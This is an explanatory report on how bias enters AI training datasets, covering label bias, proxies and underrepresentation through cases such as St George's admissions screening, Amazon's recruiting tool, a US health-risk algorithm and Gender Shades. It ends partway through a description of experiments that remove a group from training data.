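# Bias in AI training datasets and how the pursuit of performance entrenches it

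## What a training dataset is and what it means to call it biased

A training dataset is the set of examples from which an AI system learns, and it is biased if any property of those examples leads the system to serve some groups of people worse than others. Most AI systems today use machine learning, which means they pick up statistical patterns from records of past decisions, measurements, text or images rather than following rules written by an expert. If those records reflect past discrimination, leave people out, or measure the wrong thing, the patterns will have the same faults. One of the best-documented early cases, at a British medical school in the 1980s, did not involve machine learning in the modern sense.

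In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a computer program to do the initial screening of applicants. The school's assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen wanted to save labour and make the judgements more consistent. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote rules that imitated their decisions, and by 1979 had a program that agreed with the selection panel 90 to 95 percent of the time. From 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

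The selectors had been marking down women and people with non-European names, so the program did too. The application form did not ask about race; the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. In 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, walked past an office where an administrator was running the program and asked him to change two entries on an application. As Collier (2020), in *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder*, tells it, the applicant scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. The gap of 18 fits what the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated, went on to find: 15 points for a non-European name and about three for being a woman. (IEEE Spectrum describes these as deductions. On Collier's figures they must have been additions, with a high score counting against the applicant.)

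In the editorial *A blot on the profession*, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) estimated that St George's Medical School may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or race. They wrote that the program had added no prejudice of its own and had only reproduced the selectors'. The Commission published its report in February 1988. The school accepted the allegations as proven, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988).

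Franglen's test could not have caught the problem, because copying the panel's prejudices raised the program's score as much as copying its judgement did. The test was also crude. Sixty applicants in 2,000 is 3 percent, so if "agreement" meant agreement about whom to interview, deleting the rules on race and sex would have changed the figure by only a few points. IEEE Spectrum reports that when colleagues questioned the weight given to names and birthplaces, Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would have only marginal effects.

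Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, treats the school's old admission files as training data. Strictly speaking Franglen did the fitting by hand, but the parts correspond closely enough to introduce the vocabulary:

- A *training dataset* is the collection of examples from which a model learns its behaviour. Here the examples are past applications.
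- A *feature* is a recorded property of an example that the model may use to make its prediction, such as academic record, surname or birthplace.
- A *label* is the recorded answer attached to an example, which the model learns to predict. Here it is the panel's decision.
- A *model* is the set of correlations between features and labels, in a form that a computer can apply to new cases.

In machine learning, the computer finds the correlations itself. In Zuiderveen Borgesius's example, a computer is given e-mails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and it finds which phrases and sender addresses are associated with each label.

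Race, sex, age and disability are *protected attributes*, characteristics on which the law restricts unequal treatment. At St George's, surname and birthplace served as a *proxy*, a feature or combination of features from which a protected attribute can be inferred. Because of proxies, deleting the protected attribute from the data does not work as a remedy. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls that approach "fairness through unawareness" and rejects it, since other features usually encode the same information. A CV may reveal a person's sex through their name, and a browsing history may reveal it through many individually weak clues.

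### Two meanings of "biased"

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition from an international standard, under which a property of the data counts as a bias if leaving it uncorrected would make an AI system work better for some groups than for others. This definition is workable, but it covers two faults that need different remedies. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes them.

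Data can misdescribe the world because the sample doesn't match the population the system will serve, or because the measurements are wrong more often for one group than for another. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of immigrants who borrowed from informal lenders and repaid them. Formal bank records omit those repayments, so the data understate how reliable these borrowers are.

Data can also describe an unequal world accurately. Suresh and Guttag (2019) note in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that in 2018 women made up 5 percent of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States. An image search for "CEO" that returned one woman in twenty would match that figure, but a better count of chief executives would not settle whether it should. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about crime. Even if someone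 could measure crime perfectly, producing data free of bias in the statistical sense, crime rates would still reflect social conditions, including how the law defines crime.

Careful measurement corrects data that misdescribe the world, but it can't remove bias from data that already record an unequal world accurately. This second kind is usually called *historical bias*. Mitchell and colleagues think it may call for different data collection, and that in some cases it has no technical solution.

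A dataset can misdescribe people in different ways, and each needs a different correction. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's, and it improves when she collects more photographs of women. Her colleague has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, trained on ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it rarely picks women. He also collects more examples of women, but nothing changes. The smile detector suffered from *underrepresentation*, which means that a group makes up a smaller share of the data than of the population the system will serve. The hiring model suffered from *label bias*, which means that labels are systematically wrong, or measure the wrong thing, to one group's disadvantage. Collecting more examples didn't help because their ratings came from the same source.

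If measurement errors are purely random, they cancel out with enough data, and a model reaches the same answer that perfect measurements would have given. But errors that lean one way for one group do not cancel, so a larger dataset only narrows the model's uncertainty around the wrong answer.

Which fault the St George's files had depends on what the label is taken to mean. The files accurately recorded whom the panel invited, but if the label was supposed to show who would make a good doctor, which is presumably what the school wanted to know, they were wrong in a way that hurt women and ethnic minorities. I think many disputes about whether a dataset is biased are about what the data are supposed to represent.

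People also disagree about the world that the data describes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a dependence that in principle should not exist between a relevant variable and a sensitive characteristic. Whether someone finds historical bias therefore depends on what they already assume about the groups. Someone who assumes that the groups are fundamentally equal will attribute a recorded difference to injustice or mismeasurement, while someone who takes the data at face value will see it as a legitimate reason for unequal outcomes. The dataset alone is not enough to determine who is right.

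### Where bias can enter

Bias can enter at every stage of building and using an AI system. The world the data comes from may already be unequal. Sampling can miss people. The Alan Turing Institute's *Bias Mitigation* guide gives the example of a symptom checker that learns only from smartphone users, so its data includes too few elderly people. Labelling substitutes something recorded for the thing that matters, such as "a doctor prescribed pain medication" for "the patient was in pain". Filtering, the choice of which web text or images to keep for training, can remove more of one group's material than another's. Training can force a single pattern onto groups that differ. Suresh and Guttag note that a standard blood marker for diabetes varies with ethnicity and sex, so a single model may not work especially well for any group. In deployment, people may use a system for something it wasn't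 designed to do, as when courts consult a tool that predicts reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence. The resulting decisions then shape the world from which the next dataset is collected.

### Measuring the difference between groups

To say that a system performs worse for one group, we need a measure of performance, and there are several. For example, a hypothetical medical school uses a model to choose applicants for interview. We will assume, unrealistically, that we know which applicants would succeed in the course.

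| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed, invited (true positives) | 48 | 24 |
| Would succeed, rejected (false negatives) | 12 | 16 |
| Would fail, invited (false positives) | 12 | 6 |
| Would fail, rejected (true negatives) | 28 | 54 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of suitable applicants invited | 80% | 60% |
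| Accuracy | 76% | 78% |

The four counts for each group form a *confusion matrix*, a table that compares the model's decisions with the correct ones. D = 1 means the model flags a person (here, picks them for interview), and Y = 1 means it should have. The measures are then conditional probabilities.

- The *selection rate* is P(D = 1), the share of all applicants whom the model picks. *Equal selection rates*, which researchers also call demographic parity, would require the same figure for both groups. Here it is 60 percent against 30.
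- The *false positive rate* is P(D = 1 | Y = 0): among people who should not be flagged, the share who are. In group A that is 12 of 40, and in group B 6 of 60.
- The *false discovery rate* is P(Y = 0 | D = 1): among people who are flagged, the share who should not have been. That is 12 of 60 in group A and 6 of 30 in group B, or 20 percent for each.
- The *equal opportunity gap* is the difference between the groups in P(D = 1 | Y = 1), the share of deserving people whom the model correctly accepts. Here it is 20 percentage points.

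An interviewer at this school would see no difference between the groups, since four in five of the applicants interviewed are suitable in both. But a suitable applicant from group B has a 40 percent chance of being rejected, twice the chance in group A. Mitchell and colleagues associate the false discovery rate with the viewpoint of the decision-maker, who knows only what the model predicted, and rates calculated among people with the same true outcome with the viewpoint of the people being judged. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is slightly higher for group B, so a developer who checked only accuracy would conclude that the model worked well for that group.

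Which error is more serious depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. In this example, they receive an opportunity. If a flag instead leads to a fraud investigation or a night in jail, false positives wrong the people flagged, and the false positive rate matters most. In general, no model can equalise all these measures at once when the groups differ in their true rates and prediction is imperfect, so somebody has to choose which measures to prioritise.

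Hardt and colleagues object to requiring equal selection rates across groups for two reasons. A school could meet that requirement by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the percentages matched. And if the true rates differ between groups, the requirement forbids even a model that makes no mistakes. Equal opportunity, the formal criterion they introduced, always allows such a model.

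That advantage depends on the accuracy of the label. Suppose St George's had computed an equal opportunity gap for its program, treating the applicants the panel had chosen as the deserving ones. A perfect copy of the panel would have accepted all of them, whatever their sex or race, so the gap would have been zero. To find the discrimination, the school would have needed independent evidence of who was suitable, and it could not observe how the applicants it rejected would have done. Equal selection rates require no label, which Mitchell and colleagues give as one reason to consider them when the recorded outcome is unreliable.

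### What "effectiveness" means

For decades, Ferrara (2026) writes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, developers judged their systems by a single figure, such as accuracy on a fixed set of test cases. In this report, *effectiveness* means whatever figure an organisation uses to decide that a system works. It may be accuracy, a score on a benchmark (a shared test for comparing models) or, in a business, revenue or the number of leads (prospective customers) that a marketing system generates. *Effectiveness-driven development* means building and choosing systems by such figures, with fairness secondary or unmeasured. Ferrara gives the example of a credit model that maximises a lender's overall profit but refuses creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflect the old practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

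Effectiveness and fairness do not always conflict. Hardt and colleagues observe that their fairness criterion becomes easier to meet as a model becomes more accurate, although in other settings making a model fairer reduces its accuracy somewhat. At St George's, the administrators let the program replace human selectors on the evidence that it agreed with the panel, but it could have agreed perfectly only by reproducing the panel's prejudice. When does the pursuit of effectiveness keep bias in place, and when does it help to remove it?

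## How past discrimination gets into the labels a model learns from

A model learns to predict its labels, so if discrimination shaped them, the model learns to predict the results of discrimination. Some labels are past human decisions, like the interview invitations at St George's. Others stand in for something nobody recorded, as when developers use arrests to represent crime or medical spending to represent illness.

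### Labels that are past decisions

The best-known recent case is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that the company had trained the tool's models on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system treated men and women differently. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers made the models neutral to those terms, but the models also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at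 its recommendations.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents Amazon as an example of the problem with using past hiring decisions as the outcome. That may be right, but Dastin does not specify what the label was. A model that scored candidates by their resemblance to past applicants would have favoured men because most applicants were men. St George's is the clearer case because Franglen is known to have fitted his rules to the panel's decisions.

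How much damage can a biased label do? Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, model label bias as a process that flips some people's true labels, with a probability that depends only on their group and on the true label itself. The rate of favourable labels in the data is then:

recorded rate = (share of qualified people whose label survives × true rate) + (share of unqualified people whose label flips × (1 − true rate))

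In a simple example, two equally large groups of applicants, A and B, all have the same record on paper, and 60% of each group are qualified. The data list a fifth of B's qualified people as unqualified but are otherwise correct, so B's recorded rate is 0.8 × 60% = 48%. The employer accepts anyone whose predicted chance of being qualified is at least 50%.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups together |
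|---|---|---|---|
| Truly qualified | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Recorded as qualified | 60% | 48% | 54% |
| Decision at a 50% cut-off | accept all | reject all | accept all |

A model that can infer the group predicts 60% for group A and 48% for group B, so it accepts all of A and rejects all of B. A model that cannot infer the group predicts 54% for everyone, so it accepts everyone, as a model trained on correct labels would.

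The data mislabel 12 of every 100 applicants from group B, but the model rejects all 60 who are qualified. If the labels are a selection panel's old decisions, the panel accepted 48 of every 100 applicants from group B, and the model that replaces it accepts none. Lowry and Macpherson wrote that the St George's program merely reflected the bias already in the system, but a model that uses a cut-off can make that bias worse.

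This happens because a cut-off rejects everyone below it, however close they are. If the data had mislabelled 16% of B's qualified people, the recorded rate would have been 50.4% and all of group B would have got in, but at 17% the rate would have been 49.8% and none of them would. The label bias in effect raises the 50% bar to 62.5% for group B (50 ÷ 0.8). Applicants whose true chance is between 50% and 62.5% get in if they belong to A but not if they belong to B, and the bias changes nothing for anyone else. Real applicants have many different records, so the harm depends on how many of them fall within that range. Ranking applicants and taking the best does not avoid the problem, since everyone in A with this record would outrank everyone in B with the same record.

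It may be too crude to assume that the chance of a flip is the same however strong the applicant is. On that assumption, a group B applicant with a 99% chance of being qualified would have a recorded chance of only 79%. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, instead imagine a labeller who wants to be accurate and departs from the truth only as far as their bias requires. If the bias concerns selection rates, it multiplies the odds of a favourable label by a fixed factor for each group. A factor that lowers 60% to 48% lowers 99% only to about 98%. This seems closer to how prejudice works in a selection panel, where an outstanding application leaves little room for doubt. For borderline applicants, though, the two models give almost the same result, because the bar for group B is still about 62%.

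### Why deleting the protected attribute does not help

In this example, a model that could not infer the group would have made the right decisions. Deleting the protected attribute rarely prevents that inference, because proxies remain in the data, as they did at St George's. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites a 2009 study that predicted men's sexual orientation from the share of their Facebook friends who identified as gay.

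Even an imperfect proxy can reproduce discrimination. Suppose the employer's model uses applicants' postcodes but not their groups, and that a share *q* of the applicants from one postcode belong to group B. Their recorded rate is 60% − 12% × *q*, which drops below 50% once *q* exceeds five-sixths. The model therefore rejects everyone from a postcode where nine in ten applicants belong to group B, including those in group A. Removing the obvious proxies isn't enough either. Amazon's models each recognised about 50,000 terms, so neutralising a few left plenty of others that could indicate sex.

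Deleting every proxy often makes a model less accurate, because some proxies are relevant to the decision. A surname is irrelevant to whether someone will make a good doctor, but where they studied may reflect their training and also correlate with race. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who conclude that ensuring decisions do not systematically disadvantage protected groups means accepting less accuracy overall.

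### Labels that stand in for something else

Organisations often want to predict something vague or unobservable, so somebody has to choose a measurable substitute. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, this definition puts them at a disadvantage even if they do the job better. This can happen even when the attendance records are accurate and nobody judges any of these employees unfairly.

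Coston describes a similar choice at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the department labelled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy, which treated honest mistakes as fraud. Investigations later found that the algorithm made more errors for some groups than for others, including by disability and age.

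Courts in the United States use risk assessment tools to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) notes that developers leave race, ethnicity and gender out of the inputs, but all the tools it examines compute scores partly from arrest history. The tools are also trained to predict future arrests, because nobody has a record of all crimes. Arrests depend on where the police are as well as on what people do. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, cite research in Seattle which found that the concentration of police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Because arrests are both an input and the label, policing affects both the evidence the model uses about a person and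 the outcome it learns to predict.

Criminal justice data lack the true outcome, so researchers can rarely measure how far the label departs from it. In health care, researchers had both the label and the true outcome.

### The health-risk algorithm

In the 2010s many US health systems ran programmes that gave patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. Places were expensive, so the health systems used commercial algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with its inputs, its label and the patients' later medical records.

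The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, covering age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

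The algorithm looked fair when judged against its own label, cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A simple comparison of averages would have hidden this gap, because Black patients were sicker and so cost more overall, $8,442 against $7,540 for white patients.

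Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues look for other causes. They suggest transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and differences in how doctors perceive Black patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more preventive care.

The developer chose cost because the programme was partly meant to save money, insurers already held good data on spending, and predicting cost was standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, but they point out that these programmes reduce costs mainly by preventing emergencies, and that they increase spending on primary care. Even an organisation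 that cared only about money might have done better to predict avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. For the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, the table gives their share of all costs, their share of all chronic conditions, and the percentage who were Black.

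| Label | Total costs captured | Avoidable costs captured | Chronic conditions captured | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the label it was trained on, and each could also predict the other labels to some extent. But changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group.

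The study's most widely repeated figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different exercise. In the original algorithm's list of automatically identified patients, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. These swaps relied on health data that became available only after the algorithm had made its predictions, so the rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is the better guide to what a developer could achieve by changing the label.

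Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference that was not statistically significant. If they had instead chosen the patients with the worst predicted health from each such group, the figure would have been 26.9%.

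### What has followed

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the findings. In that dataset, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed only the label, to one that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, they were planning to include the improvement in a future version of the algorithm. The paper did not name the product, and Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019) reported that eight leading health insurers declined to comment.

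Later work suggests that the problem was common. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), which draws on the same research, describes algorithms aimed at the wrong target as "far more common" than algorithms trained on an unrepresentative population. This judgement is based on experience rather than a count, and it comes from a group that had become known for finding this fault. Still, a wrong target is easy to overlook because the usual checks compare the model's predictions with the label.

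Spending is still the label in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, which pays private plans using formulas that predict what each patient will cost. Some groups have lower spending because they have less access to doctors and more undiagnosed illness, so the formulas can preserve the gap (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). Researchers tested two corrections on the claims of 4.3 million beneficiaries. One constrained the formula to meet "fair spending" targets for certain racial and ethnic groups, and the other adjusted payments afterwards. According to Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, the formula can be made fairer without losing overall predictive performance.

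Obermeyer and colleagues prefer to use a count of chronic conditions as the label, which is better than cost but still misses undiagnosed illness. A patient has to see a doctor to be diagnosed, so the count probably understates illness among people with poor access to care.

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare labels because they had data on both spending and health. For developers who lack the true outcome, Coston proposes a statistical test. It checks whether a model predicts an acceptable outcome, such as graduates' grades, better than it predicts something it should not predict, such as race. The model passes only if its expected error is larger for race than for every acceptable outcome. Coston tried this in an admissions setting, where the model passed for gender but not for race. Failing is inconclusive because sound models can also fail. The health-risk algorithm, despite its fault,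 would probably have passed with cost as the acceptable outcome, because it predicted cost well and its scores were only a weak guide to race. The test could have caught the fault only if someone already suspected that cost was the wrong outcome to predict.

### When more information makes predictions worse

Developers commonly give a model every feature they have, expecting it to ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this can fail when the label is a proxy for the outcome of interest, as arrests are for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Because it takes fewer offences to build up the same arrest record there, that person has probably offended less, provided neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour. Yet they are more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood as a feature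 therefore improves the model's predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

Their formal condition concerns a true outcome *Y*, a recorded stand-in *Y′*, a candidate feature *Z* and the other features *X*. If the model's prediction is linear in *Z*, leaving *Z* out improves predictions of *Y* whenever

sign Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) = −sign Cov(*Y′*, *Z* | *X*).

When, among people who are otherwise alike, a feature rises with the stand-in label but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse, including it moves their predictions apart in the wrong direction. This can't happen if the label differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, and in that case more information helps.

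But a developer can calculate only one of the two covariances, because the other involves the unobserved truth. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the idea to 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, but they had to simulate who went on to reoffend. Leaving out neighbourhood improved the predictions when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than otherwise similar people, and worsened them when they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. A developer can use this result to identify which assumption matters, but not to check whether it is true.

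A firmer test compared two models trained to predict cost on a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' health data. One model had 150 features, and the other had only the 128 that described current health, with past spending and demographics removed. However many places the programme had, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it selected more Black patients. Cost was still the wrong label, but the smaller model had less information about how spending differs from need.

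Leaving race out of a model can make it less fair. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) found that models without race and ethnicity missed more recurrences among minority patients than among white patients, and that including them made the models fairer. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024), records of family medical history were less complete for some racial groups, so a model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race raised the Black share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%.

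In the family history case, the fault was in a feature whose entries meant different things for different groups, and a model given the group could correct for that. In the hiring example, the label was at fault, so a model given the group learned the discrimination. Using race as an input can also do harm if the adjustment for it is wrong. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) describes a formula for kidney function whose adjustment implied that Black people had healthier kidneys than otherwise similar white people, which could delay or prevent a transplant. In 2020 the US Congress asked a federal health agency to review algorithms that use race and ethnicity. A review limited to those would have missed the health-risk algorithm, which did not use race.

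## When it matters that a group is missing from the data

In the health-care study, the models that predicted cost were trained on data from thousands of Black patients and still ranked them too low, because cost was the wrong label. In other systems, the training data include too few people from a group, or none. Underrepresentation is probably the best-known explanation for biased AI, and the usual remedy is to collect more examples. Whether this works depends on why the model performs worse for the underrepresented group.

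### Why scarcity can do harm

Suppose a classifier guesses whether a photograph shows a man or a woman, and hair length is the only thing it can use. In group A, 90% of short-haired people are men. In group B, where many women wear their hair short, 40% are. If group B makes up a share *p* of the short-haired people in the training data, the percentage of men among all of them is

90% − 50% × *p*.

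A model that minimises its total errors will label short-haired people as men whenever more than 50% of them are men, which is the case until group B makes up 80% of short-haired people. The model is then wrong about 60% of the short-haired people in group B and 10% of those in group A. Raising group B's share from 5% to 50% would not change any of its decisions, because the model uses one rule for both groups and the rule with the fewest total errors is the one that fits the group that is larger or has the stronger pattern.

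Now suppose the model also has features that reveal the group, so it can learn a separate rule for group B. Whether it learns the right rule then depends on how many examples it has from group B, whatever their share of the data. If it has only 25 short-haired people from group B, there is a 15% chance that most of them happen to be men, and the model learns the wrong rule. With 101 such people, the chance falls to about 2%, and further examples add little. Real faces vary in far more ways than hair length, so a real system needs many more examples to reach this point.

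If short hair meant the same thing in both groups, the model could learn the rule from group A alone, and leaving out group B would do no harm.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold in 2017 to label faces as male or female. The test sets that researchers used for such software contained mostly light-skinned people, who made up 80% of IJB-A, a US government set, and 86% of another. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A.

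The researchers therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their populations' skin tones and for the high share of women in their parliaments. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the first three as lighter and the last three as darker. The table gives the percentage of each group that each program misclassified.

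| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper calls these figures one minus the positive predictive value, which would make them false discovery rates, but its totals only add up if they are shares of each group.)

Overall accuracy ranged from 88% for IBM to 94% for Microsoft, and these averages hide the failure on darker women. Older test sets would have hidden it even more. For example, if IBM's error rates for each group were applied to the mix of people in IJB-A, its overall accuracy would have been about 95%. A group's absence from the *test* data can therefore cause harm of its own, because nobody finds out that the model fails on that group.

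Poor photographs could have explained some of the difference, since the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and included people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and nobody else.

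The study could not establish that underrepresentation in the training data was the cause, because none of the companies had disclosed what they trained on. The researchers suggest that darker skin may correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) cites later research suggesting that hairstyle, facial structure and clothing may matter more than skin type. The results for Face++ also suggest that skin tone is not the whole explanation, since it did better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned women. If hairstyle is the real difficulty, adding dark-skinned faces will help only if those faces have the hairstyles missing from the data.

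### Later tests of face analysis

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites a 2019 follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini, which found that the companies had responded by updating their systems and had substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker women. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) later tested commercial and open-source systems on a new set of faces, many of them from the Global South. Every system still predicted gender less accurately for women than for men from the same region. For cricketers from the Global North, the gap ranged from nearly 3% for Microsoft to nearly 10% for Face++.

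Face recognition is a different task, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. A false negative means the software fails to match two pictures of one person, and a false positive means it matches pictures of two different people. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested recognition algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. According to NIST's summary, which Explore AI Ethics (2019) reposted, false positive rates varied much more between groups than false negative rates did.

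False negatives and false positives seem to have different causes. NIST's results page *FRTE Demographics*, with tables from March 2025, links false negatives mainly to image quality, such as poor lighting of dark-skinned faces. False positive rates differ between groups even when the photographs are good, possibly because the training images underrepresent some groups. A model trained on few faces from a group presumably learns less about what distinguishes its members, so it rates strangers from that group as more similar. More training images from that group might therefore reduce false positives, while reducing false negatives may require better cameras and lighting.

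False positives are especially serious when police compare one photograph with a large database, because they can make an innocent person a suspect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. One of those arrested was Porcha Woodruff, who was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking while eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

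In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that differences between groups were shrinking among the latest algorithms for a related task, estimating age.

### A test set that people agreed to join

To test for such differences, developers need photographs of many kinds of people, along with reliable information about who they are. Most have used images collected from the web without permission. In November 2025, Sony AI released an alternative called the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) says they come from more than 80 countries or areas.

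Everyone in the photographs signed a consent form, which warned of risks such as deepfakes, and received at least the local minimum wage for their time. Participants can withdraw later. Sony then removes their pictures, issues a new version and tells everyone who downloaded the old one to delete it. But Sony cannot undo software that others have already built with the data.

To make its dataset diverse, Sony asked its data vendors for roughly equal numbers of people across 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry. Participants described these characteristics themselves, so nobody had to guess them from a photograph. The vendors did not fully meet the targets. Older people and people with lighter skin are underrepresented, and younger people and those of African or Asian ancestry are overrepresented. The project also excluded minors, people who did not pass a short English test, and residents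 of mainland China and four US states, including California and Texas.

Collecting the images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total was roughly $74 per photograph, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

*FHIBE*, a post by the Sony team for Springer Nature's research community, reports that models tended to work better for younger people and people with lighter skin, although this varied by model and task. CLIP, a model that links images with text, misgendered people based on their hairstyles. BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, disproportionately associated people of African ancestry with rural settings and with crime. Underrepresentation may explain some of the differences in accuracy, but it less obviously explains the association with crime. A model could learn that association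 from captions, and more photographs with similar captions would strengthen it.

Sony forbids using FHIBE to train models, except in work on detecting or reducing bias. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader says the team did not want people to use the dataset's demographic labels to train race or gender classifiers. The dataset can therefore show which groups a model fails, but it does not supply the training examples the model may have lacked.

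### Removing a group on purpose

Tests of finished products cannot isolate the effect of underrepresentation, because the products differ in many other ways. Ceccon and colleagues instead altered the training data. They took seven datasets that fairness researchers often use and identified a historically disadvantaged group in each. They used one dataset, Adult, twice, once for sex and once for marital status, which made eight settings.

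In one set of experiments, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the group from the training data. In another, they kept the group but flipped 20%, 80% or all of its positive labels to negative. A positive label was usually favourable, such as a high income or good credit. In the two medical datasets, having the condition was the positive label because it leads to treatment. They then tested every model on unaltered data, which still included the group, and repeated each experiment ten times.

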